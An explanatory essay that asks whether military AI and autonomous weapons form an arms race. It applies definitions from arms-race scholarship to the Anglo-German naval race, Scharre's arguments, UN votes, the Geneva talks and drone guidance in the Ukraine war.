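# Military AI and Autonomous Weapons as an Arms Race

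## What an arms race is, and what counts as military AI

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up or improve their weapons unusually fast, each in response to the other. The standard examples are the battleship programmes of Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear programmes of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In 2015, prominent researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be almost unavoidable if any major military power pushed ahead with artificial intelligence (AI) weapons. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) describes "AI arms race" as a catchphrase that both critics and supporters of military AI now use.

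Most AI, though, is a tool that companies and consumers buy for ordinary work, not a weapon. The phrase "AI arms race" may fit better when it covers only what armed forces buy: drones, autonomous weapons (which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), and software that finds targets or proposes plans for commanders. Ukraine, Russia, the United States and China are all working on such systems. Whether they are racing depends on what turns ordinary arming into a race and which of these systems contain any AI, and the phrase leaves both vague.

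### Three attempts at a definition

*Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016) traces both the term and the phenomenon to the nineteenth century, when industrialisation sped up changes in ships, rifles and artillery. The image first came up in the British House of Commons in March 1894, when William Randal Cremer, a campaigner for international arbitration, attacked the navy's budget as part of a "mad race". The image has always been slightly awkward because an arms race, unlike a running race, has no start or finish. The word "race" also implies that the arming is headlong and irrational, when it may be deliberate and even prudent.

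Cold War scholars tried to turn "arms race" from an accusation into a concept. In his 1971 article "The Arms Race Phenomenon", the strategist Colin Gray wrote that an arms race requires, at a minimum, two or more parties that see themselves as adversaries, are "increasing or improving their armaments at a rapid rate", and shape their forces in light of what the others have done, are doing and may do next. Mark Rolls quotes this definition in *Arms Acquisitions, Defence Spending and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (2015), a paper from CSS, a New Zealand research centre. Under this definition, a state can race by building better weapons without building more of them. The parties also don't have to be states. Gray's opening example, included in the extracts in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, is the Ulster and Irish Volunteers, who armed against each other between 1910 and 1914.

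Gray gave no figure for "rapid", but Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) did. It defined a race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations", and required that the growth come from the military rivalry and not from domestic forces outside it. The countries also had to have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depended heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending, based on a historical average, at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In a race it exceeded 10 percent and could reach 20 or 25 percent. A budget doubles in about sixteen years at 4.5 percent annual growth, about seven at 10 percent, and about three at 25 percent. Scharre later used Wallace's growth rates to argue that military AI spending falls short of a race.

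To score a pair of rivals, Wallace smoothed each side's spending curve and multiplied the two rates of increase. Multiplying them reflects the requirement that the increases be "simultaneous". If both sides' spending grows by 10 percent, the score is 100. If one side's grows by 25 percent and the other's by 1 percent, the score is 25, the same as if both had grown by an unremarkable 5 percent.

Barry Buzan and Eric Herring, in *The Arms Dynamic in World Politics* (1998), place military activity on a scale instead of setting a threshold for an arms race. One end is maintenance, the routine upgrading that every armed force does as equipment ages and technology advances. The other end is the arms race, a term they reserve, as Mahnken and colleagues report, for states "going flat out or almost flat out in major competitive investments in military capability". Arms competition falls in between,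 and Buzan and Herring treat "build-up" as a near synonym for it. "Build-up" is more useful in a narrower sense, to mean rapid growth in a state's forces whether or not anyone else is responding.

The advantage of a scale is that a case can move along it. Buzan and Herring thought the direction of change was a better guide than a strict but arbitrary dividing line. Rolls applied this idea to Asia, where real defence spending rose by 2 percent in 2011, 4.5 percent in 2012 and 4.7 percent in 2013. That is ordinary growth by Wallace's numbers. Rolls concluded that East Asia was not in a race but was moving away from maintenance at an increasing pace. The drawback is that almost any rising budget counts as movement towards a race, so the scale needs some fixed tests as well.

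### Five tests

These definitions give five tests for an arms race. The first is rivalry, which comes from Gray's adversaries and Wallace's interdependent policies. The second is a military object, which the word "armaments" implies. Older writers hardly needed to spell this out. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American policy institute, points out that observers of past races could simply count battleships, missiles or bombs. The third test is abnormal growth, which comes from Wallace's growth rates and Buzan and Herring's phrase "flat out". The fourth is reciprocity, from Gray's clause about attending to the other side, and the fifth is an external motive, from Wallace's exclusion of domestic causes.

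| Test | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Each government treats the other as a likely enemy and plans forces for that fight | Only one side sees an adversary, or neither figures much in the other's plans |
| Military object | The thing that multiplies or improves is a weapon, or a system that forces use to fight | The growth lies in goods that companies and consumers buy |
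| Abnormal growth | Spending, numbers or quality on both sides rise far faster than in those forces' own past | Routine replacement, or a surge on one side only |
| Reciprocity | One side's purchases change in timing, type or number because of the other's | Purchases follow an earlier plan, or both sides are reacting to the same new technology |
| External motive | Records and decisions show that the rival drives the buying | Domestic politics, industry or commercial demand explains it better |

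Reciprocity is easier to claim than to show. It doesn't require imitation. RSIS (2010), a Singapore school of international studies, gives the example of a country that acquires attack submarines, whose rival may respond by seeking better submarines or by investing in ways to destroy them. Attention to a rival is not enough to establish reciprocity. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, described Washington and Moscow as "almost desperately attentive" to each other's programmes, but still agreed with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed. Buzan argued that states modernise continuously even without a particular rival, for fear of falling behind, and that fast innovation blurs the boundary between maintenance and racing. Two armies may therefore buy the same new device in the same year without either responding to the other.

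The test of external motive concerns why a state is buying weapons at all. A government that names its rival in every speech but buys exactly what it planned ten years ago would pass this test and fail the test of reciprocity. Gray conceded in 1971 that in practice it is extremely hard to separate decisions aimed at a rival from those made for domestic reasons, and that the rival probably can't safely ignore the resulting weapons either way. So a purchase made as a favour to a shipyard may still provoke a response abroad. Honest observers will disagree about motive more often than about the other tests.

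### The naval race, worked through

The contest between Britain and Germany is about as famous as arms races get, which makes it a good check on the tests. Matthew Seligmann's chapter in Mahnken and colleagues supplies the figures. British naval estimates rose from £36.8 million in 1904–5 to £48.7 million in 1913–14. The German naval budget rose from 233.4 million marks in 1905 to 478.9 million in 1914. The average annual growth rate is the final figure divided by the first, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one:

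- Britain: (48.7 / 36.8)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 3.2 percent a year
- Germany: (478.9 / 233.4)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 8.3 percent a year

Neither country's growth rate reaches 10 percent. The figures are also in current prices, so any inflation makes the real rates lower. Multiplying the two rates, as Wallace does, gives a little over 26, barely more than the 25 for two states each growing at a normal 5 percent.

The threshold excludes the best-known arms race in history, probably because it is too crude for this use. Wallace's figures refer to a country's whole military spending, while these budgets cover only its navy. A nine-year average also smooths out any burst within that period. Money is a poor measure of quality, too. HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, outclassed every battleship afloat. Eight years later, the *Queen Elizabeth* class was almost 80 percent heavier, and its lead ship cost about £3.0 million,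 compared with £1.8 million for *Dreadnought*.

The same budgets also show that a high growth rate can mislead. The Royal Navy's spending on oil fuel grew more than two-hundredfold, from £3,614 in 1902–3 to £770,000 in 1913, because it had started from almost nothing. Spending in a new category will nearly always grow very fast at first. For drones and military AI, 10 percent growth is therefore little more than a marker, because its significance depends on the starting sum.

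The naval case is much stronger on reciprocity. In early 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, was preparing to cut its budget. Then he received details of a German plan to add 15,000 long-service officers and men and keep more ships ready all year. Britain would face 25 battleships in the active German fleet instead of 17. Churchill dropped the cuts, and the navy kept more of its own ships in full commission in home waters. When Germany failed to find the crews, Churchill noted that three fewer German ships than expected would be in full commission and scaled back the planned British increases in proportion. A response that goes down as well as up is very good evidence that the rival caused it. This evidence comes from confidential memoranda that historians read decades later, and nobody has the equivalent for the drone programmes of the 2020s.

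The Anglo-German naval race also meets the rivalry criterion, though with a delay. In 1897 Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, who designed the German programme, named England as the most dangerous naval enemy, but the British Admiralty and public did not acknowledge Germany's hostile intent until 1902. Historians disagree about whether the German programme had an external motive. Some attribute it to the Kaiser's admiration for the Royal Navy, or to Tirpitz's ambition for his own department. Followers of the historian Eckart Kehr see a domestic strategy that used battleships to bind industrialists and workers to the old elite. Seligmann thinks all of these played a part, but that the wish for diplomatic leverage, above all over Britain, mattered most. Since the motive still appears mixed after a century of archival work, verdicts on current programmes should be tentative.

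### The security dilemma

In a 1978 article, Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. The others can seldom tell whether new weapons are for defence or attack, so it is prudent for them to assume the worst and perhaps respond. As Scharre explains, drawing on the political scientist Charles Glaser, a rival's loss of security is not a problem in itself and may even deter the rival. It becomes a problem if the rival's response leaves both sides no safer than before, or worse off. The dilemma can lead to an arms race, but states may also face it for years while their budgets barely move. States can also race out of greed. Before 1904 Japan armed against Russia partly to prepare for an attack, as Mahnken and colleagues recount, and no reassurance about Russia's intentions would have removed that motive.

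### When the rivals are already at war

Most of this theory assumes that the countries involved are not yet at war. Samuel Huntington's influential 1958 essay defined an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments". In the text reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he mainly asks when such races lead to war and when they take its place. Wallace measured arming before a dispute to see whether the dispute would escalate. Of the 28 disputes between major powers that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) reports substantial criticism of both Wallace's index and the choice of disputes, so the size of that gap is open to doubt. Wallace's design also does not cover countries that are already fighting.

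Countries at war pass several tests for an arms race too easily. They are certain to be rivals, and military spending jumps in almost any serious war, with the enemy as the obvious reason. Ukraine and Russia therefore meet the tests of rivalry, abnormal growth and external motive, but this is very weak evidence of an arms race between them. High production in wartime also doesn't necessarily mean a growing arsenal, because an army that builds a million drones and loses a million has no more than it started with.

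An arms race differs from other military buildups in that each side responds to the other. Biologists use "arms race" for the adaptation and counter-adaptation of predator and prey, such as camouflage against eyesight, and Scharre finds this sense useful for some military competition even though it lies outside the traditional definition in security studies. In the First World War, for example, Germany turned to chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a significant advantage. Showing the same pattern in a current war requires dated sequences in which one side introduces a new weapon, the other develops a countermeasure, and the first then changes the weapon in a way that makes sense only as a response. Growth in one kind of weapon is more fairly compared with growth in the rest of the same war effort, because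 if drones and artillery shells multiply at the same rate, the increase reflects general mobilisation rather than an arms race in drones.

### What the software does

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that can be steered by a person or by software. In the simplest arrangement, remote control, a person watches a video feed and flies the drone to its target. Software may keep it level, but the attack usually fails if the radio link is lost.

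Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, usually toward a target a person has chosen. For example, the operator selects a truck on the screen, and the onboard software follows the truck's image from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Basic image tracking can do this with fixed rules, while more capable versions use machine learning, meaning software that has learned from many examples what a truck looks like. Terminal guidance therefore may or may not be AI in the modern sense.

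In autonomous target selection, the machine chooses the target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) quotes American submissions to the United Nations that describe weapons that find and choose their own targets and attack them with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". Some critics object that this description could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They have a point, because autonomy is older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it. It homes in on radar with simple tracking functions and behaves predictably. A machine-learning system can find targets that emit no signal, but it may also fail in unfamiliar surroundings in ways its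 operators can't easily foresee.

Drones in a cooperating swarm coordinate by sharing what they detect and dividing the work among themselves, without a pilot for each one. Fifty drones flown by fifty people at the same time are not a swarm. Coordination is separate from the decision to kill, since a swarm could search an area on its own and still wait for a person to approve each strike.

Decision-support software, which may have no physical body, finds or ranks targets or proposes plans for a human commander, who makes the decision. It is not an autonomous weapon, yet it may depend on AI far more heavily than most drones do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore define their own category, which covers systems that need machine learning to function and use it to help decide, or advise on, the use of lethal force. This excludes the Harpy, which doesn't need machine learning, but includes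 targeting software such as the Pentagon's Project Maven. They also observe that a single loitering munition can switch between waiting for a human's approval and acting alone, depending on the mission. Its level of autonomy may therefore be a setting, which can't be determined from a photograph of the wreckage.

Even specialists lump drones and AI together. The same paper's table of military systems includes those with documented "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so it lists both the Geran-2 and the Lancet. The Geran-2 is a Russian attack drone that, in its basic form, flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. The Lancet, also Russian, is a loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to find targets.

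Confusing drones with AI weapons matters most when people count them. Suppose an army buys 100,000 drones one year and 300,000 the next, while the share with AI guidance rises from 2 to 5 percent. The number of AI-guided drones then rises from 2,000 to 15,000. Calling all 300,000 drones AI weapons exaggerates the number twentyfold, although purchases of AI-guided drones grew faster than drone purchases overall. Drone budgets also overstate spending on AI, because they cover motors, batteries, radios and explosives. Decision-support software may be undercounted, because a ministry can buy it under a general computing contract that no list of weapons includes. Drone totals are good evidence of a drone build-up, but measuring a build-up of AI requires knowing how many guidance modules or software licences an army has bought and whether soldiers switch them on.

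## The dispute over calling military AI an arms race

American officials were using the phrase "arms race" by the end of the 2010s. Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States wasn't in it yet, and he asked for more investment. In 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, countered that there was no such race.

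### Scharre's argument

Scharre starts from the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon such as a missile. He takes the comparison from Horowitz (2018), whose *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* called such technologies "enabling". Countries may well be racing to adopt AI across their economies, but a contest over AI in factories and hospitals is not an arms race. In the long run, that contest could still affect their power more than anything their armed forces buy. The precedent is the industrial revolution. Between 1790 and 1900, Europe's share of the world's manufacturing rose from about a quarter to 62 percent while China's fell from roughly a third to 6 percent, and Europeans turned their economic lead into military strength.

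Armed forces do put AI into weapons, so Scharre also checks whether this meets Wallace's definition of an arms race. He accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the definition's conditions about rivalry.

Scharre thinks spending on military AI is far too small for an arms race. Bloomberg Government, a research service, estimated that the United States put $5 billion into AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Scharre admits that such estimates are crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Adding private investment would raise the total, but it would also weaken the case for the word "arms", because most of that money doesn't go into weapons.

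Others had raised similar doubts. Heather Roff objected in a 2019 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Scharre quotes, that the framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". A year earlier, Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) had acknowledged clear military competition among the United States, China and Russia but called for a different framing. Its example of American progress was Project Maven, which had started using algorithms against the Islamic State group, an enemy that was not a serious competitor in AI.

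### What the spending figure can show

The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology is a good objection to the phrase "AI arms race", which also covers chatbots and factory software, but a much weaker objection to a claim about self-guiding drones. In the 1900s steam turbines drove power stations and ocean liners as well as HMS *Dreadnought*, but the *Dreadnought* was still a weapon.

A bigger problem with the spending argument is that the 0.7 percent is a share of one country's budget in one year, while Wallace's definition is about growth on both sides. His 10 percent threshold also applies to a country's total military spending. For AI alone to raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in a year, with all other spending flat, AI spending would have to grow fifteenfold, from $5 billion to $75 billion. If it doubled, the whole budget would grow by about 0.7 percent. Spending on a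 new kind of weapon will therefore fall short of the threshold in its early years almost regardless of how fast it grows.

Applying the threshold to AI weapons alone is the obvious fix, but it needs a justification, because spending in any new category starts near zero and easily passes the threshold, as the Royal Navy's spending on oil fuel did. Historians can reasonably look at the British and German naval budgets on their own because each country measured its fleet against the other's. Military AI should be treated the same way if rivals measure themselves by it, or if it begins to displace other weapons in their plans. Without evidence of either, a fast-growing AI budget may be ordinary modernisation.

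Arms races are often criticised for consuming national wealth without leaving either side ahead. Military AI was not doing that at an estimated 0.7 percent of the American defence budget. But Scharre's own worries are about accidents and the loss of human control, which have little to do with spending. The estimate also predates the 2027 US budget request, which includes much larger sums for autonomous weapons.

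### A competition in adoption

Scharre has kept to his view. In a more recent podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, according to its published summary, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and described the contest with China as an "adoption competition". On this view, the contest depends on which side's military organisations can change enough to use the technology. A rise from 0.7 to 1 percent would be an increase of about two-fifths in AI's share of the budget, though both figures are rough and may not count the same things.

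Scharre (2026) blames slow American adoption on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change, rather than on ethical scruples. If he is right, the pace of American buying depends largely on the Pentagon's own offices, and a Chinese drone programme can speed it up only as far as those offices allow. That seems a better argument against reciprocity than the budget share, though it doesn't rule out a strong external motive.

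Speaking to the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Scharre suggested another comparison, the Space Race, which was an intense rivalry over a technology with both military and civilian uses. In his essay for CEPA, James Lewis found the arms-race idea unhelpful for measuring AI competition and for making policy. American leaders still talk about winning. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance", according to an essay from the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame. Scharre approves of the Pentagon's emphasis on speed, provided that its work on making AI systems trustworthy catches up.

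### A race in speed

Scharre concedes that one kind of military competition could resemble an arms race in the biologists' sense. Machines can make some decisions faster than people. If one army automates a decision to save a few seconds, its opponent's human operators may be too slow to keep up, which gives the opponent a reason to automate too. Neither side keeps its advantage for long, and both end up with less control. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster than humans working with machines, even if the decisions were bad.

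In financial markets, automated trading in milliseconds has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices swing suddenly, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading for a set period. States at war have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any similar halt themselves. Some Chinese scholars have speculated about a battlefield "singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making, and American writers call a similar scenario "hyperwar". These writings are evidence that people in both countries have thought about the problem, but not that either military has automated anything because of the other.

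A race in speed might barely show up in a budget, because an army can hand a decision to software by changing a setting on a weapon it already owns. Wallace's threshold would miss that, so changes in how weapons work should also count as evidence. In 2021 there was little evidence of this kind. Armed forces needed automation mainly for the close defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, and Scharre presented anything wider as a possibility. He also pointed out that commanders want effective control over their own forces, which gives them a reason not to hand too much to machines.

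His other fear is that competitors will rush AI systems into service before testing them properly. He therefore advised governments not to claim that an AI arms race exists, since the claim may encourage others to take shortcuts. One of his main examples is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off vertically. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members in April 2000. The case is a good example of haste, but it does little to illustrate racing, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline and no foreign rival was involved.

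### The early warnings

Many people who warned of an AI arms race in the 2010s were predicting one. The researchers who signed the 2015 open letter treated the race as still preventable. They were worried partly because autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so many armed forces could afford to mass-produce them.

In a 2017 article in the journal *Survival*, Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer expected autonomous weapons to spread easily because much of the underlying technology is civilian. They also expected these weapons to make crises more dangerous, because opposing systems could react to each other faster than people could step in. Like Scharre's argument about speed, theirs was based on the properties of the technology, and it didn't depend on measuring anyone's arsenal.

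Two surveys from 2019 examined countries' work on military AI. Justin Haner and Denise Garcia, writing in *Global Policy*, compared the weapons programmes and investments of leading developers, including the United States, China and Russia. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, reviewed military AI in seven countries. Such surveys are evidence that several states were working on military AI and that some pairs of states met the rivalry test, but they can't establish reciprocity.

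Scharre disagrees with the early warnings less than his title suggests. He denied that a race existed in 2021, but the signatories of the 2015 letter hadn't said that one did. According to TIME's profile of him, he too worries that a lack of coordination could lead to a dangerous arms race.

### Resolutions and votes at the United Nations

Governments have used similarly cautious wording. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first mentioned the risk of an arms race, according to the press summary in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), member states expressed concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", along with miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons to armed groups. A state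 could vote for that wording and still agree with Scharre that no race had begun.

The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia both opposed it, but neither voted against the paragraph that mentions an arms race, on which the Assembly voted separately. That paragraph received 149 votes for and none against, with 8 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

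Their explanations, in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), are mostly about treaty talks. The American delegation objected in particular to two paragraphs, one praising the progress of a draft text in Geneva and one looking ahead to "future negotiations". Russia's delegation also objected to the push for a treaty. It argued that existing international law already covers autonomous weapons, opposed "artificial bans", and said such weapons can be more effective than human-operated ones and reduce errors. It complained that several paragraphs, including the one on an arms race, discussed only risks, and said it would abstain on the arms race paragraph.

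The votes had been different a year earlier, in December 2024, when Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against and China was one of 15 states that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), the United States also changed its position on a separate resolution about military AI in general, voting for it in 2024 and against it in 2025. American diplomats said the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare connects this with President Donald Trump's call to win a "race" for global dominance in AI. Russia opposed the same resolution, but its delegation complained that the text promoted an exclusively Western approach and exaggerated the dangers, according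 to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

Votes like these are weak evidence about why a state buys weapons. A government may resist treaty talks because it fears a rival, because its arms industry wants customers, or because it dislikes the forum, and its vote would look the same in each case. The American reversal came after a change of president, which suggests that domestic politics played some part. Rivals also vote together. France, Russia, North Korea and the United States all voted against a resolution about AI in nuclear command systems, according to Klare and a United Nations summary. These states can hardly all be reacting to the same enemy, though they may share an interest in avoiding restrictions.

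The abstentions in 2024 are more suggestive of an external motive. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained, and all have obvious reasons to fear Russia and to want any weapon that might stop it. But Iran, Saudi Arabia and Fiji abstained as well, and other evidence, such as procurement decisions, would be needed to show what motivated any of them. Voting yes doesn't prove restraint either, since the resolutions ban no weapons.

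### The Geneva talks

The United States and Russia say they prefer the talks in Geneva held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2023 they told an expert group to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which, as Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out, did not commit any country to a treaty. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the group's draft, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty.

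On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations on rules at the convention's review conference in November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026, and in a video message he urged delegates towards "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026).

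The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Because the convention works by consensus, the result reflects what the most reluctant governments would accept and is weak evidence of what the other major powers wanted.

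Activists also told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. If that is right, the weapons diplomats have discussed for well over a decade were still uncommon in late 2026. Most of the evidence for or against an arms race therefore has to come from the far more common drones that use some of the same software while a person still chooses the target.

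## Jamming and self-guiding drones on the Ukrainian front

Much of the evidence about such drones in combat comes from the war in Ukraine. The typical short-range attack weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually straight into the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Kirichenko (2025) put the drones' share of casualties at 70 to 80 percent. Both are rough wartime figures, but either would make the radio link between pilot and drone well worth disrupting.

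### Jamming and the answers to it

It is unclear which side first attacked with piloted drones. At the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's most common FPV drones had 7-inch propellers, and its forces have since moved towards 9- and 10-inch models that carry more and fly further, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes a Russian army that was unprepared for the scale of drone use and relied on volunteers for much of its training and supply, which suggests that Ukraine was ahead early on.

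Russian forces have jammed drones since 2022. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone can't pick out its pilot's commands or a satellite navigation signal. Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers described two Russian methods to CSIS. Portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres protect a valuable vehicle or gun by cutting the drone's link to its pilot in the last moments of an attack. Larger stations disrupt drones over much wider areas. Ukraine also jams drones, and sometimes brings down its own.

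A pilot can escape a jammer by switching to a frequency it doesn't cover, until the enemy widens the jamming to match. The clearest example involves scouting drones made by the American company Skydio. Its older X2 used fixed frequencies, because Skydio had built it to American military requirements from the early 2010s, and Russian jamming ruined its reputation in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. By the company's account, the response took up to two years. Other frequency changes are harder to date because a retuned radio looks much like the old one.

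Russia was the first to use software that can finish an attack after a drone loses its link to the operator. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates the first Russian use of machine vision, on the Lancet-3 loitering munition, to mid- or late 2023. In February 2024 Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent of the Lancet-3. Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March, roughly three to nine months after the first Russian use. The institute, an American research group, relies on combat footage, public statements and press reports, so its dates show when each side's work became public, not when development began. Both sides had been paying more attention to machine vision since at least mid-2023, and Ukraine wanted it to overcome Russian jamming as well as to match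 the Lancet.

The Lancet's software may not have been very capable. Footage from January 2024 showed one of the drones locking onto an armored vehicle, then swerving at the last minute into a pile of debris. The following month, Western experts questioned whether the software could recognize objects reliably.

Russian developers were meanwhile working on a much simpler solution, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Armies have guided missiles by wire for decades. Russia's fibre-optic drones caused Ukraine serious trouble from mid-2024, and about a year later Ukraine was still racing to catch up with Russian production, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cable's weight reduces the drone's explosive load and flying time.

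Terminal guidance reached cheap drones on both sides at about the same time, so it is hard to say that either side imitated the other. Russian developers tested the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. The Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages, appeared at the front in May 2024, and every mass-produced version now has basic terminal guidance. A Ukrainian colonel told an interviewer quoted by DroneXL (2026) that Ukrainian pilots have used TFL-1, a guidance module made by the company The Fourth Law, since March 2025. Litnarovych reported that the manufacturer Vyriy began mass-producing an FPV drone with the module as standard in September 2025.

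Both sides also have ways to counter the guidance. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. This badly hurts terminal guidance, because a pilot still needs the video link to find a target. But Russia may have placed the jammers there for reasons other than defeating terminal guidance. Troops also use decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their recognition software on new footage.

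### How terminal guidance works

A pilot using The Fourth Law's module finds a target on the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target and the software takes over, with one algorithm tracking the target and another flying the drone. The drone keeps flying towards the target if its link to the pilot fails, though some systems let the pilot steer it towards a weaker part of the target while the link still works.

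TFL-1 works against portable jammers because it takes over from the pilot for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a report in Le Monde summarised by RBC-Ukraine, while a portable jammer reaches only 200 to 300 metres. The pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammed area. Wide-area jamming is harder to beat. VGI-9, another common Ukrainian system, has a crude remedy, a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can see again.

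The software is simpler than the term "AI" suggests. Operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so the drone will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin. The Molniya's version follows a moving shape that stands out from the background, without identifying it as a tank. This method is cheap and robust, though it may not count as AI in the stricter sense.

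### Hit rates, prices and numbers

Published figures for the effect of terminal guidance vary a good deal.

| Whose figures | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian operators and manufacturers, interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% |
| The Fourth Law, which makes TFL-1 | No rate given | Two to four times as effective |
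| Test data on TFL-1, reported by RBC-Ukraine | No rate given | First 10 launches all hit |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in pilot skill. A poor pilot whose hit rate rises from 12.5 to 75 percent improves sixfold, while a skilled pilot who goes from 40 to 80 percent only doubles the rate. Guidance helps poor pilots most, which matters to an army short of trained people. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use such systems in 30 minutes to a day.

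Ten hits out of ten is weak evidence, because a system with a true hit rate of 74 percent would produce that result about one time in twenty. A rate that counts only drones that locked on also leaves out every drone lost on the way. This may explain why a Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, still said in May 2025 that the technology was "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on front-line drones. Its quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, and their cameras couldn't recognise one from 500 metres. A fair test would have the same pilots attack the same kinds of target with the software on and off. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that guidance helps a lot, but not to rely on any particular estimate of how much it multiplies the hit rate.

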